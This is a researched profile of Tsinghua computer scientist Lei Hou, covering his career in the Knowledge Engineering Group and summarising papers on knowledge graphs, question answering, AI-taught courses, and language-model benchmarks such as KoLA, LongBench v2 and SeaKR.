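# Lei Hou: career and research at Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group

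## Lei Hou's career at Tsinghua and main collaborators

Lei Hou (侯磊) is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Hou belongs to the department's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which Juanzi Li leads, and has published with Li since 2010. Hou works on knowledge graphs and large language models. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists the Tsinghua researcher as *Lei Hou 0001* and has entries for 17 other people named Lei Hou.

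A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Paris, capital of, France". A program can answer questions by following these links, for example from Paris to France and then to France's currency. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict and produce text. It also holds facts, but they are spread across billions of numerical settings, so researchers can't look them up as they would in a database and have to question the model instead. They often do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems. Much of Hou's later work is building benchmarks.

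Every paper in Hou's dblp entry has co-authors, so author roles matter for credit. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper and is often a senior member of the team.

### Training and present rank

Hou received a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2010 and a doctorate in the same subject from Tsinghua in 2016. According to an older Chinese CV on X-MOL, a website for scientific literature, the doctorate ran from September 2010 to June 2016. Hou then held a postdoctoral post in the same department from July 2016 to June 2019 and a faculty post from July 2019. Hou's whole research career has been in this department, apart from visits to the University of Leuven in Belgium in 2011 and the National University of Singapore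 in 2014.

Hou's visit to Leuven coincides with a "Tsinghua-Leuven" project listed on Li's faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Juanzi LI*. The project, WebInsight, ran from 2009 to 2011 and studied how web documents relate to one another and change. It may be why Hou went to Leuven, but Li's page doesn't mention the visit.

Neither CV gives the title of Hou's thesis or names the adviser. The obvious guess is Li, who is second author on all five of Hou's first-author papers, four of which appeared by the year of the doctorate. But author lists can mislead about supervision, as the case of Jifan Yu below shows.

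Tsinghua University's *Lei Hou*, the department's English profile, had the heading "Assistant Professor" in a December 2025 copy and "Associate Professor" by June 2026. The employment list below the new heading still gives Hou's current job as "Assistant Professor", from July 2019 to the present. The most likely explanation is that Hou was promoted and the department updated only the heading. The profile gives no date for the promotion, which could have come earlier than the six months in which the heading changed.

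X-MOL lists the post Hou began in July 2019 as 助理研究员, literally "assistant researcher", a rank on the research track that Chinese universities have alongside the teaching track. Tsinghua's English profile lists the same post as "Assistant Professor". That profile does not include Hou's current title in Chinese, so "associate professor" is the safe description, and anything more exact would be a guess.

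### The Knowledge Engineering Group

KEG had existed for well over a decade before Hou joined. In its profile on OpenI, a Chinese platform for AI projects, the group says it began in 1996 and describes its field as knowledge engineering for networked environments. It lists its main topics as social network analysis, news mining, the semantic web (an effort to make the meaning of web pages readable by machines) and knowledge graph construction. It names Xinhua News Agency, Tencent and Huawei as partners.

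Li took her doctorate at Tsinghua in 2000 and joined the computer science department in 2001, after postdoctoral work in electronic engineering. Ontolog Forum's *Juanzi Li* gives her title as "Principal, Knowledge Engineering Group". *Juanzi Li*, a short biography on the conference-talk site Underline, also lists her as director of the Knowledge Intelligence Research Center in Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Hou's affiliations in dblp include that institute and the abbreviation KIRC, which fits the centre's name.

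Hou began with subjects that Li was already working on. Hou's first paper, from 2010, reports RiMOM's results in that year's contest for ontology matching, which means finding terms with the same meaning in two differently organised bodies of data. Li held a national grant on ontology matching from 2010 to 2012. Hou's doctoral research later dealt with news, and Li's group had long ties to the news industry. Li was the fourth author of a national standard for marking up Chinese news, and she led the development of software for it that Xinhua uses in its editing systems.

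The group has since moved towards language models but has not dropped its older subjects. The popular repositories on its GitHub page, THU-KEG, are reading lists on knowledge graphs and on evaluating ChatGPT. Recent activity there includes RM-Bench, a test of models that score other models' answers.

Li gave a reason for the move at a China Computer Federation meeting in Suzhou in July 2024. According to *新一代知识工程*, a report of the meeting by 王, 王 and 陈 (2025), she said that large models hold richer knowledge than traditional static databases, but that researchers need new ways to test this knowledge because it is implicit in the models' parameters. She named four abilities to test: memorising, understanding, applying and creating knowledge. Hou's Tsinghua profile lists the same four, in the same order, as the focus of Hou's work on language models. They appear to be a programme for the group,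 and would probably feature in both researchers' work.

Jie Tang, another professor in the department, connects KEG with GLM, one of China's best-known families of language models. Sina's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026), an article on Tsinghua's place in Chinese AI, identifies Tang as the founder of Zhipu, the company behind GLM. Tang still speaks about the models as a Tsinghua professor. Tsinghua University's *AI 赋能科研教学研讨会* (2025), which includes the programme for a workshop on AI in research and teaching on 13 November 2025, lists a half-hour talk by Tang on GLM and what large models indicate about the development of artificial general intelligence.

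Li's own connection with Zhipu is less certain. Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026) describes her as a co-founder of the company and the founder of KEG in 2001. But the profile misspells her Chinese name, which is 李涓子, and 2001 is the year she joined the department, five years after KEG was founded. The claim about Zhipu may well be right, but it needs a better source.

Hou's connection with GLM is through research. Tang and Hou co-authored the 2010 RiMOM paper and a January 2026 preprint. A 2025 paper listed on the ACL Anthology's *Lei Hou* page is about distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Its seven authors began with GLM-4-9B as the teacher. Both of Hou's CVs list posts only at Tsinghua, not at Zhipu or any other company.

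### Authorship and co-authors

By mid-March 2026, dblp listed 144 conference papers and 16 journal articles under Hou's name, not counting preprints. Hou was first author five times between 2013 and 2017, always on papers about news or what the public writes about it, and has not been first author since. In 2018, as a postdoctoral researcher, Hou was second author on six of eight conference papers. By 2025, Hou was usually listed near the end, and the last two names on 14 of that year's 26 conference papers are Lei Hou and Juanzi Li, in that order.

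IR Anthology's *Lei Hou* page lists Hou as fourth of five authors on a 2026 journal article about predicting future events, and as eighth of ten on a 2026 conference paper about planning a student's course of study.

This drift is ordinary for an academic who moves from running studies to overseeing them. It limits what can be attributed to Hou, because someone else on the team probably ran most of the experiments for a recent paper, and the order of names does not show whose idea it was. Hou's role as corresponding author is firmer evidence of responsibility. On the Tsinghua University profile, Hou claims more than 70 papers in leading journals and conferences as first or corresponding author. The profile also lists a selection of 20 papers from 2019 to 2023, all with an asterisk by Hou's name, which by convention marks the corresponding author. One of them, on "skill neurons" in language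 models, has a second asterisk for Zhiyuan Liu. The profile gave the same figure of 70 in December 2025, but the figure may be some years out of date, since the selection stops at 2023.

Eight other researchers recur on these papers. Xin Lv first published with Hou in 2018, on knowledge graphs, and in January 2026 they and three others posted a preprint on training AI search agents. Its first author, Jiajie Zhang, has led papers with Hou since 2023. Jifan Yu's papers with Hou began in 2019 with one on online courses. Several later ones return to that subject, and others cover dialogue systems and testing language models. Shulin Cao joined in 2020 with work on answering questions from knowledge graphs. Zijun Yao and Xiaozhi Wang began publishing with Hou in 2021, Yao on matching database records and Wang on extracting events from text. Yushi Bai joined in 2022 and later led several papers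 on how language models handle very long documents. Hao Peng has been first author on joint papers since 2022. KoLA (2024), a benchmark of what language models know about the world, has 35 authors, including all of these researchers except Zhang.

These eight people are known only to be Hou's co-authors. Hou may well have guided some of them day to day, but the Tsinghua profile has no list of students. Hou is the corresponding author on Yu's 2019 paper about course concepts and on another that Yu led in 2023, which looks like a supervisor's role. Yet in *About Me*, Yu names Juanzi Li and Jie Tang as the supervisors of the doctorate, which Yu took at KEG. Yu is now a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua's Institute of Education.

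Besides Li and Tang, Hou's senior co-authors include Zhiyuan Liu, who appears on Hou's papers in most years from 2018. Sina identifies Liu as a co-founder of the AI start-up ModelBest (面壁智能).

### Awards and committee work

Hou's CVs list seven paper awards or nominations by conference and year, without paper titles. Four of them are fairly safe to match to a specific paper, because dblp lists only one paper by Hou in the relevant part of each conference.

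| Award | Paper | First author | Hou's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student paper, JIST 2014 | *Personalized Model Combination for News Recommendation in Microblogs* | Rémi Lam | 2nd of 3 |
| Best resource paper nomination, CIKM 2021 | *MOOCCubeX* | Jifan Yu | 12th of 19 |
| Best paper, demonstration track, ACL 2023 | *VisKoP* | Zijun Yao | 10th of 11 |
| Outstanding paper, EMNLP 2023 | *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* | Ji Qi | 7th of 9 |

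ACL and EMNLP are the leading conferences on language processing, so the two 2023 awards are the most significant. *VisKoP* is a system for querying a knowledge graph, and *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* is about how to test programs that extract facts from text. CIKM covers information and knowledge management, and JIST covers semantic technology.

X-MOL lists the other three awards: best paper at JIST in 2019, best paper at China's national conference on computational linguistics in 2018, and best Chinese-language paper at China's conference on knowledge graphs in 2017. Hou had two papers at each of the first two conferences, and either paper could have won. dblp lists no paper by Hou at the third.

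Two further honours, for larger pieces of work, were a first prize in the Qian Weichang awards for Chinese information processing in 2020 and a 2022 award for an outstanding contribution to IEEE Standard 2807, a standard for knowledge graphs.

Hou sits on the Chinese Information Processing Society's Language and Knowledge Computing Committee, which Li directs, and reviews papers for ACL, EMNLP, the general AI conference AAAI and the data-engineering journal TKDE. Hou and four colleagues edited the proceedings of the 2020 China Conference on Knowledge Graph and Semantic Computing, held in Nanchang that November. Hou is not known to have discussed AI safety, risk or governance in any talk or interview.

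## Research on news, knowledge graphs and online courses

### News stories and reader comments

Hou's early first-author papers are about news and its readers. *What Users Care About* (2013) is about "social content alignment", or matching each reader comment to the part of a story it responds to. Suppose an article on a new metro line covers the cost, the route and the noise of construction. The comment "my taxes again" belongs with the cost, even if the article never uses the word "taxes". A program that only counts shared words would miss this match, and most comments are too short to share many words with any part of a story. Hou returned to the problem in *Learning to Align Comments to News Topics* (2017). dblp also lists NewsMiner (2015), a system that analyses news so people can search it by event.

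In two other papers, from 2015 and 2016, Hou and colleagues looked at influence in the opposite direction, from the public to the news. The 2016 paper uses a Granger test, a method from economics. The researcher first predicts today's coverage of a topic from its coverage on earlier days, then adds the comments from those days and checks whether the prediction improves. With K earlier days, the two equations are:

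- n(t) = a + b₁n(t−1) + … + b_K n(t−K) + error
- n(t) = a + b₁n(t−1) + … + b_K n(t−K) + c₁u(t−1) + … + c_K u(t−K) + error

Here n is the amount of news and u is the amount of comment. In an invented example with 30 daily observations and K = 2, the squared errors add up to 40 for the first equation and 25 for the second. The test statistic is then ((40 − 25)/2) ÷ (25/(30 − 5)) = 7.5. Anything above about 3.4 is significant at the 5% level, so the comments in this example help to predict the news. The title calls the test "topic-aware" and "dynamic", which suggests that Hou's team ran it on separate topics and let the influence change over time.

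Economists say one series "Granger-causes" another when it passes this test, but the test only measures prediction. If a dam fails at night, residents will post about it before reporters file their stories, so their comments will predict the news without influencing any editor.

### How researchers build a knowledge graph

Hou's Tsinghua University profile divides knowledge engineering into representation, acquisition, integration and reasoning. Acquisition usually starts with text. From the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", an extraction program should produce the link "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw". It must also work out which Warsaw this is, since there is also one in Indiana. This second task is called entity linking, and Hou co-authored papers on it in 2017 and 2018. The 2018 paper is about collective linking, in which a program works out what several names refer to together.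 For example, a mention of Kraków in the same passage makes the Polish Warsaw more likely.

Integration joins graphs that different people have built. One graph may have an entry for "Germany" and another for "德国", and a program has to recognise from the entries' names, attributes and neighbours that both refer to the same country. XLORE, the group's multilingual graph, belongs mainly to this step. The group builds it from wiki encyclopedias, which have separate entries for the same things in different languages. Hou was fourth of six authors on the XLORE2 paper (2019) and fifth of eleven on the XLORE 3 paper (2024).

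Even a merged graph lacks many true facts. Reasoning programs try to infer the missing facts from those already in the graph, for example a musician's instrument from the person's occupation. Many of these programs need the graph converted into numerical form, a step called representation.

### Concepts as spheres and instances as points

An embedding gives each item in a graph a position in space. In TransE, a well-known early method, a relation is a shift from one position to another, so the position of Paris plus the shift for "capital of" should land near France. In *Differentiating Concepts and Instances for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Lv, Hou and colleagues (2018) objected that such methods treat a concept like "city" the same way as an instance like New York. Both are represented as points, so a concept has no region that could contain its instances.

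Their own method, TransC, represents each concept as a sphere with centre p and radius m, and each instance as a point. It has a score for each kind of fact, and a lower score means a better fit. The double bars stand for straight-line distance.

| Fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Instance i belongs to a concept | ‖i − p‖ − m |
| Concept 1 is a kind of concept 2 | ‖p₁ − p₂‖ + m₁ − m₂ |
| Instance h has relation r to instance t | ‖h + r − t‖² |

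The first score is zero or negative exactly when the point lies inside the sphere, and the second is exactly when sphere 1 lies wholly inside sphere 2. If sphere 2 is inside sphere 1, TransC uses m₁ − m₂ as the score. Lowering it shrinks sphere 1 and enlarges sphere 2. The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear. In training, the program makes false facts by swapping one item in a true fact for another, then adjusts the positions and radii until the true facts score lower by a set margin.

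In a made-up two-dimensional example, "city" has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 0.6, and "port city" has its centre at (0.3, 0) and a radius of 0.2. New York is the point (0.3, 0.1).

- New York is a port city: 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1
- A port city is a city: 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1
- New York is a city: 0.32 − 0.6 = −0.28

The third score had to be negative because the first two are, and it can never be higher than their sum. The distance from New York to the centre of "city" can't be longer than the detour through the centre of "port city". That detour is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 radius of "city". The same argument works for further nested spheres, so "is a" carries over through any number of levels.

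Lv and colleagues tested TransC on 39,374 instances and 46,110 concepts from YAGO, a public knowledge graph. One task was to sort statements of membership into true and false, with equal numbers of each. TransC's best accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 83.9% for DistMult, an older method. The team then added statements that follow from carrying membership up one level, as in the New York example. TransC's accuracy rose to 85.5%, while DistMult's fell to 70.5%. DistMult had recognised 80.1% of the true statements in the first test but only 49.0% in the second.

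So TransC was much better than the older methods at the property its designers wanted, but slightly worse at plain membership. The team's explanation is that membership facts made up more than half of the data, so the older methods fitted them very closely and did worse on other facts. On statements that one concept is a kind of another, TransC scored 83.7%, against 80.4% for the best older method.

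The geometric guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. To classify a statement, TransC compares its score with a threshold tuned on separate data. If the threshold is above zero, a point just outside a sphere still counts as a member, and these small errors can add up over several levels.

A sphere also has the same width in every direction, and the team itself called the shape "too naive". *Embedding Ontologies via Incorporating Extensional and Intensional Knowledge* (2024) lists some of the methods that followed. TransFG (2019) kept the spheres but put instances and concepts in separate spaces, and two methods from 2023 replaced the spheres with ellipsoids and boxes.

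### Answering questions with programs

Cao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *KQA Pro*, turned to questions that need several steps. Their dataset, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2022 with Hou as corresponding author, has 117,970 questions about a knowledge graph taken from Wikidata. Each question comes with its answer and with a short program that finds it. For "Which team drafted LeBron James?", the program has four steps:

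1. *Find* looks up the entry for LeBron James.
2. *Relate* follows the "drafted by" link to the Cleveland Cavaliers.
3. *FilterConcept* keeps only results that are teams.
4. *QueryName* returns the name "Cleveland Cavaliers".

The programming language, KoPL, has 27 functions. Some count results, compare numbers or look up a detail attached to a fact, such as the year of the draft, 2003. Nearly three quarters of the questions require a program to follow more than one link.

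The team generated the questions and programs together from templates, and kept only questions with a single answer. For instance, it would have rejected "What is the population of Akron?" because the graph has figures for several years. Paid workers then reworded the stiff template questions, and five others checked each new version for meaning and fluency.

People who could search the graph answered 97.5% of a sample of 200 questions correctly. The best model, BART, a language model that the team trained to translate questions into KoPL programs, reached 90.55% on the full test. Earlier question-answering systems scored at most 35.07%. One of them, EmbedKGQA, had scored 94.8% on the three-link questions of an older dataset but scored 28.36% on this test.

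Cao and colleagues credit the programs, because the training data then included the steps as well as the answers. But an older type of network that they trained on the same programs reached only 43.85%, about nine points above the best earlier system, while BART scored another 47 points higher. BART's earlier training on ordinary text therefore probably mattered more than the programs did. BART's score dropped to 77.86% when the team trained it on short programs and tested it on longer ones. All these scores are for models from 2022 or before, so they don't indicate what current models can do.

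### Whether the reasoning paths make sense

Another advantage of programs, according to Cao and colleagues, is that a user can read the steps and find the one that went wrong. This claim is fair for questions about stored facts, because the computer actually carries out those steps. It is harder to defend when a program infers a missing fact. "Multi-hop" programs do this by finding a chain of links from the question to an answer, and researchers had often presented the chain as the explanation.

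In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked such chains by hand and judged more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one case, a program correctly gave the American actor Chuck Connors's manner of death as "natural causes", but its path went through the city where he was born and died. Many people are born and die in Los Angeles and most deaths are natural, so the path was statistically likely to lead to the right answer, but it doesn't explain why his death was natural.

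To measure the problem, the team built a benchmark from 176,524 Wikidata facts. These produced about 16 million possible paths of up to three links, too many for people to judge, so the team removed the names from each path and kept only the pattern of relations, which left 96,019 rules. One rule is that a person plays an instrument if people in their occupation use it, which annotators generally found reasonable. Another is that a person acted in a film if they are married to its producer. Rani Mukherjee acted in *Veer-Zaara*, and the graph lists her as the spouse of its producer, but the marriage is no reason to believe that she was in the cast.

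Annotators marked 102,694 real paths as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and each of the 15,458 most promising rules received the average score of its paths. The remaining rules received a low default score based on samples. A program's overall score is the share of facts for which it finds any path, multiplied by the average score of its best paths.

| Program | Facts with a path (%) | Path score (out of 100) | Overall |
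|---|---|---|---|
| Most reasonable path available | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| AnyBURL, which mines rules from the graph | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| RuleGuider, the best multi-hop program | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| NeuralLP, another rule-based program | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |

RuleGuider's score is 51.7% below the maximum. NeuralLP's paths look excellent, but it found them for only a tenth of the facts. The maximum is only 63.4, so the low scores are partly due to the graph, which often has no sensible path to the right answer. Scoring rules instead of individual paths seems to have changed the results little. When annotators judged samples of each program's paths directly, the overall scores differed by 1.8 points on average.

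These results show that a correct answer can come with a readable path that isn't a good reason for it. They don't count against KQA Pro's programs, which look up facts rather than guess them.

According to the paper's contribution note, Xin Lv had the main idea and wrote the code, and Yixin Cao made major revisions. Hou, the corresponding author, joined some of the discussions and made minor revisions, as did Juanzi Li and Zhiyuan Liu.

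### From course data to AI teachers

The group's education research began with data from massive open online courses, or MOOCs. MOOCCube (2020), on which Hou was ninth of twelve authors, is a large collection of this data for language-processing research. Larger or more detailed collections followed in 2021 and 2023, along with LittleMu (2023), a virtual teaching assistant. The later MAIC (Massive AI-empowered Course) project lists MOOCCube among its team's related work.

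*From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a course in which language models do the teaching. A human teacher uploads slides. The system reads their text and pictures, writes a lecture script and adds questions, and the teacher checks the result. The student then joins a class with an AI teacher, an AI teaching assistant and AI classmates, including a "class clown" and a "note taker". A hidden manager program decides who acts next. Hou was 26th of 33 authors and not a corresponding author. Tsinghua University's article on the project, *AI-Powered Learning*, names Zhiyuan Liu as the project's leader.

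The team tried the system for over three months at Tsinghua with more than 500 student volunteers, on one course about AI and another about how to study. Raters gave the AI's lecture scripts 4.00 out of 5 and human teachers' scripts 3.86. When the AI had no access to the pictures on the slides, its score fell to 3.61. In a survey, students gave the AI teacher 4.12 out of 5 for making the goals of the course clear, but only 3.51 for feedback on their own strengths and weaknesses. The system is meant to adapt to each student, but Yu and colleagues suggest that the feedback score was lower because every student heard the same script. Students also tended to prefer a mode in which the class runs from start to finish without their input. One student spoke up in the interactive mode, received no response and went back to listening.

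The survey went to students who had completed the course, and many may not have done so. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2024), a related paper that Hou co-authored, covers the same two courses and reports that 118 of the more than 400 students recruited finished every chapter. Students who dropped out would probably have given less favourable answers. *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure for predicting dropout and intervening.

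There is less evidence on learning. In an article, Tsinghua University reports that students with AI teachers did slightly better in course tests than a group with human teachers, but it gives no scores and doesn't explain how the team chose the groups. It also puts the number of students at more than 700 and says the system is best for introductory lessons that need no hands-on practice.

Yu, Zhang-Li and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version of *From MOOC to MAIC*, with Hou again as a co-author. Its abstract still refers to more than 500 students and 100,000 learning records, so it seems to be based on the same trial. The chip maker AMD, which works with the team, describes a two-month run of the AI course that 319 students finished. Of these, 86.3% interacted with the AI characters, but this again excludes anyone who quit.

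The team has also released the software as OpenMAIC, which turns a topic or document into an interactive class. Version 0.1.0 came out on 26 March 2026, and a version with simulations, games and 3D models followed on 20 April. Hong Kong Metropolitan University has published a user guide to it.

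## Testing and improving what language models know

*KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built a year before Li's Suzhou talk, tests language models at four levels, from memorising knowledge to creating it. Hou's Tsinghua University profile lists the same four abilities. The team adapted the levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from simple recall to original work. Hou was the 31st author, and he also co-authored the group's work on long documents, false answers and where a model's abilities are located within it.

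### KoLA's four levels

KoLA has 19 tasks. Three test memorising, by asking a model to complete a sentence that states a fact. Eight test understanding, for example by asking it to identify the events in a text and how they relate. Six test applying knowledge, with questions that need several facts at once, and one of them uses KQA Pro. The last two test creating, by asking a model to continue a story or a historical account.

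Most of the tasks use Wikipedia, because the team assumed that every model had trained on it. Each level also has one task made from new writing. The team planned to collect at least 500 articles every three months, all from about the previous 90 days, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. The first round used fan fiction and news from the *Guardian*.

Since the tasks have different metrics, KoLA converts each result x into a standard score:

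z = (x − average of all models) ÷ standard deviation

It then rescales these scores to run from 0 to 100. The result measures how well a model does relative to the others. GPT-4 scored 64.3 on facts about well-known things and 68.9 on facts about obscure ones. The higher score means that the other models were further behind on the obscure facts, not that GPT-4 knew those facts better.

Creating is the hardest level to mark, because a model may hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. KoLA has each model continue a text twice, first from the opening alone and then with a list of the events in the human author's version as well. The score is the average of three similarities: between the model's two versions, and between each of them and the human one. Because the same model writes both versions, writing style can't explain a difference between them, and a close match means the model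 probably predicted the real events. In an example about the medieval rebel Simon de Montfort, the unaided version contained an invented negotiation.

The match between the two versions correlated with human ratings of faithfulness at 0.61, so it is a reasonable check. But a model scores higher for guessing what the author wrote, so a sensible but different continuation loses marks, which seems harsh for fiction.

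In September 2023, GPT-4 ranked first of 28 models overall, 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and GPT-3.5-turbo ranked second at 1.34. Among models with no training in following instructions, size had a rank correlation of 0.79 with memorising knowledge and 0.02 with applying it. Among models with such training, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.53. Yu and colleagues suggested that the training helps large models use what they know and may harm their recall. However, the two groups contain different models, so other differences between them could explain these results.

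Some of KoLA's scores look odd. On KQA Pro, GPT-4 scored 32.8, while GPT-J, a far smaller and older model, scored 49.3. KoLA graded these answers by how many words they shared with the correct one, so giving a short answer in the right format may have raised a model's score more than knowing the facts.

The rankings are now only of historical interest. Several of the 28 models had no score on some tasks because the text was too long for them, and later models can handle much longer text.

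### Questions about long documents

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models understand long texts or only find phrases in them. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Some ask the model to identify the killer in a detective novel, and others ask it to translate from a language it must learn from a vocabulary book. The rest cover sets of documents, past conversations, computer code, and tables or knowledge graphs. The team sent a question back for revision if three smaller models all got it right, or if a human reviewer solved it within three minutes.

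Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o had the best score for answering directly, 50.1%, and o1-preview, which reasons at length first, reached 57.7%. Human experts scored 53.7%, but they could give up after 15 minutes, and the median text has 54,000 words. Their score therefore measures how well an educated person can search a document they haven't read. o1-preview's four-point lead over them is also small, since a score near 55% on 503 questions has a margin of error of about four points.

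The questions seem sound. When the team rechecked 70 of them, 68 were completely correct, an error rate of about 3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% in widely used benchmarks.

It is hard to say exactly where scores stand in 2026. The official LongBench v2 leaderboard dates from May 2025. In June 2026 Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, gave 68.2 as the best average but named no model. Newer tests still find weaknesses:

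- On *LongBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.4 overall but 50.8 on the "extreme" questions. GPT-5 scored 72.6 and 48.4.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several other models did well on many of the basic tasks, but that performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder.
- On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which uses online discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0, or 66.7 when it reasoned step by step.

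These scores come from different tests, so they can't extend the LongBench v2 record. They suggest that models can still take a long text as input more easily than they can reason about all of it.

More text can make answers worse. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher when given only the most relevant passages, totaling about a quarter of the usual maximum length, than when given the full text.

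### SeaKR: deciding when to search

Retrieval, which fetches outside documents for a model to use when it answers, can prevent hallucinations, but a poor passage can cause a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have been right. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches only when the model's estimated uncertainty is high.

SeaKR measures how sure a model is by having it draft its next step of reasoning 20 times. At the end of each draft, it records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers taken from the middle layer of the network. If the model is sure of a fact, the 20 states should be similar even when the wording differs.

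SeaKR measures the spread of the drafts' states with a Gram determinant. If there were only two drafts, each state could be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the determinant would be 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Arrows in the same direction give 0, and arrows at right angles give 1. With 20 arrows, the determinant measures how much space they span together. SeaKR adds a small correction that keeps it above zero. The published scores are negative, so they are presumably logarithms, and a score closer to zero means more uncertainty.

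The system then works as follows:

1. If the score is above −6, it searches Wikipedia. The query is a draft of the next step without its least probable words, which are the ones most likely to be wrong.
2. It takes the top three passages, gives each to the model separately and measures the uncertainty again. It keeps the passage with the lowest score.
3. The model writes the step, and the process repeats until the model is ready to answer or has used up its searches.
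4. The model produces one answer from its reasoning steps and another from the passages it has collected. SeaKR keeps the one with less uncertainty.

One test question was "Who lived longer, Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville?" After the first round, the system had Saville's dates, 28 October 1930 to 22 December 2016. The model then drafted a false birth date for Jodorowsky, 7 July 1929. Its score was −4.4, above the threshold, so SeaKR searched. The first result was about a film that Jodorowsky couldn't fund, and the score barely changed, to −4.37. The second gave his real birth date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91. The third gave the same date but scored −4.88, so SeaKR chose the second. Saville died at 86, and Jodorowsky was 89 and still alive when the team's copy of Wikipedia was made in December 2018, so the answer is Jodorowsky.

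Even the best passage left the score above −6. The measure was good enough to rank the passages, but it didn't show that the model's confidence was now high.

The team tested SeaKR with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three sets of questions whose answers depend on several facts. They scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | When it searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC |
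|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | At every step | 26.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| Self-RAG | When a specially trained model asks for it | 19.6 | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| FLARE | When the model writes an improbable word | 21.3 | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| DRAGIN | As FLARE, with a different way of writing queries | 30.0 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| SeaKR | When the internal states disagree | 36.0 | 39.7 | 23.5 |

The results on simpler questions were mixed. SeaKR led by almost eight points on SQuAD and by less than one on TriviaQA. On NaturalQuestions it scored 35.5, behind Self-RAG's 40.2, but Self-RAG had trained on questions of that kind.

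Choosing which passage to use mattered slightly more than choosing when to search. On a sample of 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, SeaKR's score fell from 37.8 to 35.7 when it searched at every step, and to 35.0 when it always took the search engine's first result. With a simpler measure of uncertainty, based only on word probabilities, it scored 36.0. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the score to 48.1, a bigger gain than SeaKR's lead over DRAGIN.

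SeaKR also needs access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. And it can't catch errors the model makes consistently, because 20 drafts with the same false date would produce a low score.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. This helps with mathematics, but the evidence on whether it improves factual accuracy was contradictory. DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had become better at factual questions, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1.

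In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions that don't reason, and found that whether the reasoning models hallucinated more depended on how they were trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for correct answers, for example to maths problems. Some of the models had gone through both stages and others only one. The models had to answer from memory, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning for six of them.

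| Model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Both | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 70B | Fine-tuning only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

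The four models with both kinds of training all improved on both tests, by less than five points each time. The average scores of the other eight models all fell.

The team found two patterns in the wrong answers. In "flaw repetition", a model repeats the same mistaken idea until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", its final answer contradicts its reasoning. For example, one model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, but answered Fred Hager. (The paper marks Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.) Neither pattern explains most of the errors. On SimpleQA, DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, showed repetition in 17.8% of its wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.6%. For a model with both kinds of training, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

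The team also asked each question ten times and compared the consistency of each model's answers with their accuracy. The average gap between the two shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model with both kinds of training and grew in three models with only one kind. This matters for methods like SeaKR, which rely on consistency as a sign of knowledge. The team also looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' internal states, but nine of the ten published accuracies for this experiment are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. That looks like a copying error, so the result is best ignored.

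The study has two larger problems. It counts wrong answers, which include "I don't know" and output stuck in a loop as well as hallucinations. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they used models other organisations had trained on different data, so the training stages may not be the cause.

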